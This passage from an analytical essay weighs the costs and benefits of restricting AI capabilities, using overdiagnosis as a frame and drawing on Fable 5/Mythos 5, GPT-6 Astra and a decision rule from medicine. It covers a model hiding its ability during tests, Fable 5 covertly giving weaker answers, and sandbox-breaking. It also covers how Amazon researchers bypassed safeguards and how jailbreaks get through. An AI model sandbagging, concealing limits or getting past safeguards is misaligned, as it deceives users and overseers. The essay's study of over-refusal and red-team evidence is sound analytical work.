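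Statisticians roughly correct for related observations by dividing the number of observations by *1 + (m − 1)ρ*, where *m* is the size of each related group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this correction to similar test questions. Suppose the 20 models come in four families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family. The divisor is 3, so the 20 models count as about seven independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 14% to 36%. If all 20 models were perfectly correlated, they would count as one, and the bound would be 95%.

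### Why testing cannot fill the gap

Developers have only a few models to observe, but they can ask each one thousands of questions. In red teaming, testers try to make a model produce something harmful. Kaur asks how strongly it should count in the model's favour if they fail. The answer depends on how rare the harmful output is. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table applies Kaur's formulas to a test of that size, assuming the prompts are independent.

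| True rate of harmful output | Chance that all 520 prompts come back clean | How far a clean result favours a rate half as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 14 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1.03 to 1 |

A clean result is strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100 but very weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. For rare harms, each tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many prompts to get equally strong evidence. Kaur calculates that if testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000 shifts the odds towards the safer of the two rates by less than a factor of two. She doesn't claim that help with biological or nuclear weapons falls below that rate, because the true rates are largely unmeasured.

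Skilled testers can do better than a long list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team gets harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds shift ninefold towards the model being safe. The same shift would take about 4,400 prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But the team needs to know its 90% success rate, which it can learn only by practising on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a figure. The team's failure would also be less informative if the model recognised the test and hid its ability.

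Better testing of this kind can expose a false positive or show that a safeguard works. It can't show that a real ability is harmless, because that depends on what people do with it. Each model's whole period of use in the world counts as one trial, and there are very few such trials.

### Records that would make an estimate possible

Research on capability evaluations has paid more attention to dangers that tests miss. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how often tests fail to detect that a system has crossed a threshold, and how late they detect it. The model deliberately leaves out the harm that follows. Bova, Di Stefano and Han would like to extend it to thresholds based on risk, but say this is difficult for now because it requires more data on the harm that AI systems cause.

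To estimate overdiagnosis, researchers would need those data and a record of what developers expected. Suppose a developer restricts a model that can take over a certain kind of hospital server. The developer records the test result, the threshold and the reasons for its decision. It also predicts a 25% chance that someone would use the ability to shut down a hospital within a year if it were freely available, and promises to check the incident reports one year after an open-weight model reaches the same ability. The developer has then specified the harm, the period and the comparison in advance.

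Forty such entries might provide much stronger evidence than one. If each predicted a 25% chance of the feared attack and the abilities later became freely available, about ten should lead to the attack. If only two did, the forecasts were almost certainly too high, provided that the incident reports were complete and defences had not improved in the meantime. Forty independent chances of 25% produce two or fewer attacks only about once in a thousand times. Even if the forecasts had been exactly right, about thirty of the forty findings would have been overdiagnoses.

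This would not work for catastrophes with a predicted chance of one in a thousand, because no developer will ever log enough of them. Researchers would have to count lesser events, such as failed attempts and smaller attacks of the same kind, and estimate how often those lead to something worse. Anthropic's misuse reports are useful, but they are case studies and don't give rates. Incident reports would be more useful if they recorded which ability the attacker used, whether the attack succeeded, and what the attacker could have used instead.

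OpenAI did part of this for GPT-2. It named the harms it feared and said when it would follow up. In August 2019, it said that malicious use of the second-largest version could change its plan to release the largest. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating its own evidence because such examples might not exist. But OpenAI didn't estimate how likely each feared use was, so nobody can now measure how far off its forecast was.

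## What does it cost to restrict a capability that would have done no harm?

When a filter blocks a student's question about vaccines, the student loses the same answer whether or not the model could have helped someone build a weapon. Most of the losses a restriction causes don't depend on how dangerous the capability was, though the benefit does. The losses fall mainly on people with harmless purposes, and researchers can study them without first working out whether a capability was overdiagnosed. If it was, the restriction prevented no marginal harm, so it has no such benefit to offset the losses.

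| Cost | Who bears it | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work blocked, or done by a weaker model | Users with harmless purposes | How often safeguards intervene, and some effects on test scores |
| Weaker tools for defence | Security teams and the people they protect | Flaws that one model finds and others miss |
| Delay | Everyone waiting for the model | The length of one suspension |
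| Staff and computing | The developer and its customers | No total in money or hours |
| Users moving to less protected models | Possibly the public | No count |
| Less trust in later warnings | Developers, safety researchers and the public | Individual complaints only |

Most of the available figures concern Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to present its safeguards as effective and as doing little to limit legitimate use.

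### What users and defenders lose

When Anthropic's filters, which it calls classifiers, flag a request to Fable 5, an older model called Claude Opus usually answers instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The user loses whatever Fable 5 would have done better, which may be nothing for a simple question but a great deal for a hard one.

The average also doesn't show who is affected. If 1,000 people each have one session a day and 50 of those sessions hit a block, the rate is 5% whether the blocks fall on different people each day or on the same 50 biologists every day.

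Some of the effects on users are small irritations. Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that after a block, the conversation stays with the older model until the user switches back, and that switching back may trigger the same block again. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can hit a block because of text they never wrote. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests. If the biology classifier stops a request before Fable has written anything, the user pays for that request and then separately for the older model's answer. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it applies only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest.

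Anthropic has also published test scores for the same model with and without Fable's safeguards. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September 2026, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mythos 5.1, the model without them, scored 60.9%. Older models completed the tasks on which the safeguards intervened, so the gap of about five points probably shows what users lose even with a fallback. The gap was much smaller for the November version on a different test, of scientific work on a computer. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a difference that could easily be chance. Both tests cover a broad range of technical work, so a virologist or a security tester would presumably lose far more.

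Defenders with a weaker tool may leave a flaw unfixed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that, in tests at an unnamed security firm, one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. A team that used all of those other models but not Mythos would have missed those bugs. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities.

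Neither figure shows how serious the bugs were or whether an attacker would have found them, so nobody can convert the figures into a number of break-ins. But an unfixed bug can lead to an attack that would otherwise not have happened, which is a different kind of harm from a student's lost answer. If the restricted ability would never have helped an attacker, the restriction would have made people less safe.

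### Costs that nobody has counted

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. It doesn't say how many people moved or what work they left. The classifiers also use computing power on every request, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published what this costs.

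Business customers also lost some privacy. Anthropic required them to let it keep their Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread across many requests. It later worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the data in the customer's own storage. In November that system was still in a private trial, though eligible customers could already use the models without 30-day retention.

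Users who are repeatedly blocked may move to a model with weaker safeguards. The developer can then no longer detect their misuse, and the restriction no longer limits what they can do. Nobody appears to have counted how many Fable users left for this reason. They would be hard to distinguish from people who left over price, since subscribers were also complaining about usage limits at the time. The fallback to Opus should also have kept some users from leaving. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicts a similar effect among countries, which seems plausible. It argues that governments that see the United States limiting access to top models have a strong incentive to develop their own or turn to less restrictive partners.

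Evidence about trust comes mainly from a restriction that Anthropic did not show to users. In Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document on its safety testing, Anthropic disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the angry response from AI researchers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and decided to make the limits visible.

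So a restriction on three requests in 10,000 can lose a developer a lot of goodwill. However, the critics objected strongly to the secrecy, and users were told when Fable's biology and hacking safeguards intervened. The reactions of a few prominent critics also don't show how many people would now ignore a warning from Anthropic. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* mentioned that some people were sceptical of Anthropic's report of possible misuse of its systems for biological weapons, but it did not connect their scepticism to Fable. A survey that asked people about such warnings before and after a restriction could measure the effect, but none appears to exist.

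### The biology safeguards on Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company's assessments showed that the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough.

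One of Anthropic's tests used a virus that carries gene therapies into the body. Models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein software. Anthropic inferred that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, though it acknowledged that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The test is good evidence of the skill, but it did not measure whether that skill would help someone make a weapon.

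Anthropic knew that most of the people it was blocking meant no harm. Filters have difficulty separating dangerous from useful biology because the two often involve the same work. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

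Most of the requests blocked by even an accurate filter would be harmless if few users were malicious. In the invented million-request example, the filter wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless requests, yet 9,990 of its 10,940 blocks, or 91%, were safeguard false positives. The capability that such a filter restricts could still be extremely dangerous. Anthropic made Fable's first biology filter far broader than this, setting it to block even requests that were almost certainly benign.

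On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or biology homework.

The updated classifier would block about 150 of every 1,000 biology requests that the first one would have blocked. Anthropic evidently considered the other 850 safe enough to answer, so by its own later standard at least 85% of the original blocks were safeguard false positives. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic says it still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

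This estimate assumes that the new classifier didn't let through additional dangerous requests. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, where dual-use means useful for both good and harm. Anthropic has also described the 85% figure inconsistently. In August, it presented the figure as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it presented it as the fall in blocks on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September description is accurate, we can't tell from the figure what share of the original blocks was unnecessary.

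The first, broad classifier would have been overtreatment if a narrower filter could have given the same protection, but Anthropic had no such filter in June. It says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. The improved classifier arrived about eight weeks after launch. An eight-week delay would have deprived every user of every session in that period, whereas the safeguards of all kinds affected fewer than one session in twenty, and users usually still got an answer. Counted in sessions, the broad filter restricted use much less than waiting would have. The losses were much less evenly shared, however, since biologists lost most of what they wanted from the model and most other people lost nothing.

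Anthropic could also have launched with its older, narrower filter. The August update doesn't help to answer whether that would have led to any harm, which is the question of overdiagnosis again. The update shows that many questions were harmless, but not what a malicious user would have done with the dangerous ones.

### Researchers who still could not use the model

After the August update, Fable 5 still passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

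Those researchers may have lost a lot. At launch, Anthropic said that its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design by about ten times and had found strong candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted. But Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes such work as one part of the early stages of drug development, and says many of the bottlenecks have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability.

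Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and the model speeds up steps that take one of those years. Doing them ten times faster saves about eleven months, or 9% of the total. The other steps limit a drug company's gain just as they limit an attacker's. Someone who argues that a capability is harmless because other barriers remain should also count those barriers when estimating the benefits lost to a restriction. But many uses of biology have fewer barriers. For example, a doctor who needs help interpreting a test result can use a good answer immediately.

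The scientists also still had Opus 5, so they lost only the difference between the models. The closest published comparison is a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards. On this test, a researcher with unrestricted access to Opus 5.5 would have lost little without Mythos. But when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, the request goes to the older Opus 5, which has its own safeguards, so the scores don't show how much worse off an ordinary researcher is.

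Access programmes have since helped some scientists. In June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to use the model without the biology safeguards "in the coming weeks". By September it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, says the company had recently expanded the programme and that organisations could apply. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many scientists it has accepted or how long they waited, and one would need both figures to estimate the harm the delay caused.

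Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research for everyone outside the programme. Help Net Security reports that in early testing it made about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. If that figure and the earlier 85% reduction measured the same thing, biology blocks have fallen by about 91% since launch. Some of the later fall may have happened because biologists learned that Fable won't help them and stopped asking.

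The restrictions don't affect Anthropic in the same way as they affect outside laboratories. According to Business Standard, it has built its own biology laboratory and announced in June that it intended to run drug programmes. Its staff have used Mythos for research that Fable blocks for the public. This doesn't show that commercial interest shaped the safeguards, and turning away paying customers presumably costs Anthropic money. But a small drug company waiting for access might reasonably want someone other than Anthropic to check whether the restriction is necessary.

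### The suspension of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how a flaw could be exploited. The controls required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users of both models.

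On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Everyone had lost Fable 5 for 19 days, including people who used it to write software or analyse documents. Defenders had lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and longer if they were not in the first group to get it back. No one has published an estimate of the work this disrupted.

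Much of the disruption came from the order restricting people by nationality, although the government was worried about hacking. Anthropic could comply immediately only by withdrawing the models completely. A restriction on hacking requests alone would have left most users unaffected, but Anthropic and the government took about two weeks to build one.

The government's public explanation was brief. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the order cited national security, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote to Anthropic about "significant progress" in their talks. Neither statement shows how dangerous the government thought the demonstrated ability was. The article describes the suspension as the first time government intervention had removed general access to a model, and argues that companies need a predictable process with known standards. It discloses that Andrew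 Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board.

Anthropic says the Amazon report revealed nothing unusual and calls the reported behaviour routine defensive work. When it tested other models, many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

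This is important evidence, but Anthropic is an interested party. It wanted to sell the model, and Goldman reports that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing shortly before the launch. Anthropic also doesn't explain in its post how it ran the comparison. Reproducing a known result can be easier than finding it, especially if the tester tells the model where to look. One demonstration also can't establish the limits of what the same bypass might have produced with other requests.

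Independent evidence is scarce. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That supports Anthropic's view that the first set was already good. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and Anthropic is the only source here for CAISI's view. That reported view also covers only the safeguards, not the claim that weaker models could do the same things, and no outside group appears to have published a test of that claim.

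The government had some reason for concern beyond the one demonstration. Anthropic had disclosed in its launch announcement that the UK's AI Security Institute, in a brief initial test, made progress towards a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said that nobody had found one by 30 June.

### Was the suspension based on an overdiagnosis?

The answer depends on what the government thought it had found. The table applies Anthropic's account, assumed to be correct, to three possible conclusions.

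| What the government may have concluded | On Anthropic's account | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 has a dangerous ability to find and demonstrate these flaws | It has the ability, but weaker models have it too | Overdiagnosis, if it added no harm |
| The bypass gives users Mythos-level hacking ability | It doesn't | False positive about what users could reach |
| The bypass might give users that ability | Nobody could yet rule it out | No diagnosis |

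The first possibility resembles the invented hospital attacks, in which criminals could have bought the same code online. Other models with the ability remained available while Fable 5 was suspended, so an attacker could have used one of those. Rival models with the same ability should be judged together, and on that basis the ability might well cause marginal harm. But suspending Fable 5 alone would have prevented little or none of that harm.

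In the second case, the mistake would have been to think that the bypass gave Fable's users the same hacking ability as the underlying model, Mythos 5. Nobody would have been wrong about Mythos 5 itself, which Anthropic says is exceptionally good at hacking.

The third possibility fits the timing best. The government acted within three days of the launch, which left little time to compare Fable with other models or to explore how far the bypass went. It may simply have decided not to wait for a diagnosis. The episode is therefore a weak example of overdiagnosis, but it shows how much harm a restriction can do when nobody yet knows whether it is needed.

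### The cyber safeguards after the return

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Some users soon complained that Fable had become worse, citing more limits on coding and blocks on basic biology questions.

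Anthropic says it trained a classifier to stop a behaviour that was very unlikely to be dangerous, and that this interrupted programmers more often. That looks like overtreatment. Anthropic argues that a wide safety margin makes serious bypasses harder, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only harmless behaviour. This is a reasonable argument for having a margin, but it doesn't show that the margin needed to be wider than it was at launch. If CAISI did consider the earlier safeguards extraordinarily strong, the wider margin may have added little protection.

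In September, Anthropic said that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 "block 60% fewer false positives than before". In the same announcement, it said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. The second figure also counts interventions against real attacks. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, 20 of them against real attacks. If the new ones intervene 40 times and still stop all 20 attacks, the harmless blocks have fallen from 80 to 20, a 75% reduction. Both figures can be 60% only if almost none of the interventions stopped attacks, or if the new safeguards also stop 60% fewer attacks.

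The announcement also doesn't show whether programmers were better off than in June. Anthropic compared the new safeguards with the previous ones on Fable 5, which presumably included the stricter classifier from July, but it never said how many additional blocks that classifier had caused. If the classifier had raised blocks to two and a half times the June level, a 60% cut would only have returned them to that level.

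Part of the improvement came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 may now search for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had previously treated as ambiguous and blocked, but it still may not develop ways to exploit them. A defender's request to check a program for flaws therefore became acceptable, even though the request was the same and the classifier was no more accurate. In medicine, a committee can also immediately reduce the number of patients by raising the threshold for a disease.

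Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report, and in June the government took the model away from everyone after learning of that report. Less than three months later, Anthropic let the general public use a more capable model for the same kind of search. This suggests that Anthropic didn't think finding vulnerabilities was dangerous enough to restrict. It doesn't prove that the ability was harmless in June, since defenders had used the intervening months to find and fix flaws.

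Help Net Security reports that cyber blocks fell a further 60% with Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, more than half of the cyber blocks on Fable 5.1 added no protection, even after the September improvements. Defenders still can't use Fable for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, so they have to accept an answer from Opus 4.8 or get access to a less restricted model.

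## When is restriction right even if the capability may be harmless?

A developer usually has to decide whether to restrict a capability before anyone knows whether it would do harm. Restriction can be right even if the capability later turns out to be harmless, just as a doctor can be right to treat a patient who turns out not to be ill. Doctors may treat someone for malaria even when it isn't very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. Before starting chemotherapy, which is very toxic, doctors want to be almost certain that the patient has cancer.

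Pauker and Kassirer turned this intuition into a formula in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). If *B* is what a patient with the disease gains from treatment, and *H* is what a patient without it loses, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above *1 / (1 + B/H)*. For example, if the treatment helps the sick nine times as much as it hurts the healthy, the doctor should treat when the probability is above 10%.

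### A rule for restricting a model

A similar rule for AI is to restrict a capability when *p × L × e > C*. Here *p* is the chance that the capability would cause serious marginal harm if unrestricted, *L* is the size of that harm, *e* is the share of it that the restriction would prevent, and *C* is the value lost by restricting. The break-even chance is *C / (L × e)*.

Suppose a capability could cause $1 trillion of harm, and a restriction costing $200 million would prevent half of it. The restriction is worth its cost if the chance of harm is above 1 in 2,500. Suppose a developer restricts 1,000 real capabilities, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing this much harm. On average, 999 of them are harmless, so 99.9% of the findings are overdiagnoses. But the restrictions cost $200 billion in total and prevent an expected $500 billion of harm, so the policy is right.

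This is equivalent to Pauker and Kassirer's formula. The developer pays the $200 million whether or not the capability is harmful, so *H* is $200 million and *B* is $500 billion minus $200 million. *B/H* is then 2,499, which again gives a threshold of 1 in 2,500. The table shows how far the threshold moves when one of the invented figures changes.

| Change | Break-even chance of harm |
|---|---|
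| None | 1 in 2,500 |
| The restriction costs $2 billion | 1 in 250 |
| Attackers have good substitutes, so it prevents only 1% of the harm | 1 in 50 |
| The harm would be $10 billion | 1 in 25 |

Rival models with the same ability have to be judged together here too. Suppose ten developers have such models, and the chance of harm is 1 in 100. If only one developer restricts its model, it prevents 1% of the harm, saving an expected $100 million at a cost of $200 million. If all ten restrict their models and prevent half of the harm, they save an expected $5 billion at a cost of $2 billion. Applying the rule to one company at a time would not bring this about, but a government or an agreement between the developers could.

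A restriction also has to do better than the alternatives. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold as a link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and the decision to act or not. But restrictions come in degrees too. Suppose a narrow filter costs $50 million and prevents 40% of the harm, while a broad one costs $200 million and prevents 50%. At a 1-in-2,000 chance of harm, the broad filter has an expected net gain of $50 million, and the narrow filter has one of $150 million. Choosing the broad filter would be overtreatment even though it passes the rule.

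### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows *p*. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success would add 0.4 percentage points, or 1 in 250, to the risk of a catastrophic outbreak. That is ten times the break-even chance in the first example, so if it were right, it would easily justify a restriction that cost $200 million and prevented half the harm. But the estimate may be unreliable, because these forecasters had just misjudged the laboratory trial. We can't get the number from experience either, since it would take about 7,500 unrestricted models without a catastrophe to show that the chance was below 1 in 2,500.

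A developer who is unsure of *p* can use a probability-weighted average. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% probability that the chance of harm is 1 in 100, and a 90% probability that it is 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 1,000, so the developer should restrict the capability, even though it thinks the risk is probably far too small to justify a restriction. A colleague who gives the 1 in 100 case a probability of 1% gets an average of about 1 in 9,100 and should oppose the restriction. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by that much, and no available evidence would show which of them is right.

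The total cost also doesn't show who bears it. A total of $200 million could be $1 for each of 200 million users or $20,000 for each of 10,000 biologists. The rule gives the same result in both cases, though the second is much harder to defend. Vetting the biologists and exempting them from the restriction can spread the cost more fairly and reduce the total.

The rule also treats the decision as final, but a developer can lift a safeguard later, whereas it can't recall weights it has published. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 5,000 chance that publishing a model would cause a trillion-dollar harm. Publishing then has an expected loss of $200 million. Restricting the model permanently would halve that loss but cost another $200 million, for a total of $300 million, so publishing is the better of these two options. Now suppose the developer could also delay for three months, at a cost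 of $50 million, while researchers find out for certain whether the capability would do harm. The developer could then publish the model if it is harmless and restrict it otherwise, for an expected loss of about $150 million, including the cost of the delay.

Pauker and Kassirer's approach allows for this third choice. They derived one threshold above which a test is worth doing, and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. With the figures above, the developer should publish at once if the chance of harm is below about 1 in 10,000, restrict at once if it is above 75%, and otherwise wait for the answer. Real evaluations can't provide that answer, so waiting is worthwhile over a much narrower range of probabilities, mainly when further tests might expose a false positive.

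### What developers did when they were unsure

Anthropic and OpenAI have several times imposed safeguards without establishing that a model had the capability in question. Neither company appears to have published estimates of *p*, *L*, *e* or *C* for these decisions, but their documents show what evidence they considered sufficient.

| Date | Model | The company's conclusion | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
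| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the need for stricter protections | No diagnosis |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treat as "High" in biology, without definitive evidence | No diagnosis |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treat as "High" in cybersecurity, without definitive evidence | No diagnosis |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cannot rule out "Critical" in cybersecurity | No diagnosis |
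| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Meets "Critical" in cybersecurity | Diagnosis |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The company's policy requires these for a model that can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific or technical training in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also requires them if Anthropic hasn't yet determined that a model is far enough below that threshold. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some stand-in tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

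Anthropic also expected to need these protections soon and wanted to practise with them and refine them first. The benefit of practice doesn't depend on whether Opus 4 was dangerous, and the decision rule doesn't include it. The protections were also fairly narrow. At first the filters covered only biological weapons, and they targeted long, multi-step assistance rather than single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. A narrow restriction burdens users less, so a smaller chance of harm is enough to justify it. The broad biology filter on Fable 5 a year later needed a stronger justification, and Anthropic claimed to have stronger evidence for it.

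ChatGPT agent was an OpenAI system that could research a question online, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The tests in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave mixed results. The model scored below the median expert on questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Seven outside experts thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but also that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI designated the model "High" partly because its previous models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together cross it. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers.

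The decision on GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a company can reach "cannot rule out" from good test results. OpenAI reviewed past cyberattacks that did severe harm, found that each required three skills, and chose a test for each skill: finding useful exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls doing very well on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for "High". Failing a test can therefore clear a model, but passing all three doesn't settle whether it is "High". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all. Its predecessor had fallen short on consistency, though the two models scored 90% and 87% on that test, which OpenAI called comparable.

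OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, describing GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). If the model turns out to lack the ability, Altman's statement would be a false positive, but the system card's would not.

OpenAI later made a diagnosis with GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, then kept testing.

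Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome. Astra did much better than the previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

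This is good evidence that the ability was real, because leaked answers can't explain how Astra found unknown flaws. It is weaker evidence that Astra could do the same to "many" critical systems, since the published examples cover only a few, and it can't show whether the finding was an overdiagnosis. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run.

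### Where medicine is a poor guide

A man with low-grade prostate cancer may reasonably accept a higher risk of death than his doctor would in order to avoid incontinence after surgery, because he would suffer either harm himself. When a biologist accepts a higher risk of attack in exchange for a better model, most of that risk falls on other people.

The developer isn't well placed to choose for them either. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and would lose all of it in a trillion-dollar disaster. If it bore the full $200 million cost of restriction and counted only its own losses, it would restrict only when the chance of harm was above 1 in 250, not 1 in 2,500. It could also restrict too much, because users bear many of the costs of restriction and the company doesn't have to compensate them.

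Unlike tumours, which don't change their behaviour to get around treatment guidelines, attackers adapt to safeguards. When OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, up from 59% for the previous model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, about 59% of attackers would succeed at least once in ten tries. The real figure should be lower because OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. A single success may also be of little use to an attacker. Anthropic argues that AI would contribute to biological and similar weapons mainly through long, repeated interactions, so its ASL-3 filters focus on "universal" jailbreaks that work reliably.

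Safeguards are probably weakest against the most capable attackers. In its August 2026 post on Fable 5, Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a programme could spend months looking for a jailbreak. But it needs the model less than an amateur does, so a low *e* against states matters most if the model can do something their scientists can't.

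New tools can make a harmless ability dangerous after an evaluation has ended. ChatGPT agent combined abilities from two earlier OpenAI products. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that it performed about as well as an earlier model, o3, on tasks that didn't benefit much from searching and analysing many sources. But on ten hard biology questions that required a literature search, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which made a gain more likely, but the result still suggests that better access to sources helped. OpenAI accordingly describes its results as a lower bound.

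How long a restriction is useful also depends on how soon other models gain the same capability. Suppose a model would be in use for two years, with the risk spread evenly over that time, and an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months. A restriction that stops 80% of the harm until then and none afterwards prevents 20% of the total. If the developer keeps the restriction for the full two years at a cost of $200 million, the break-even chance is 1 in 1,000. If the developer lifts it after six months, the cost falls to $50 million and the break-even chance to 1 in 4,000, which makes the restriction easier to justify.

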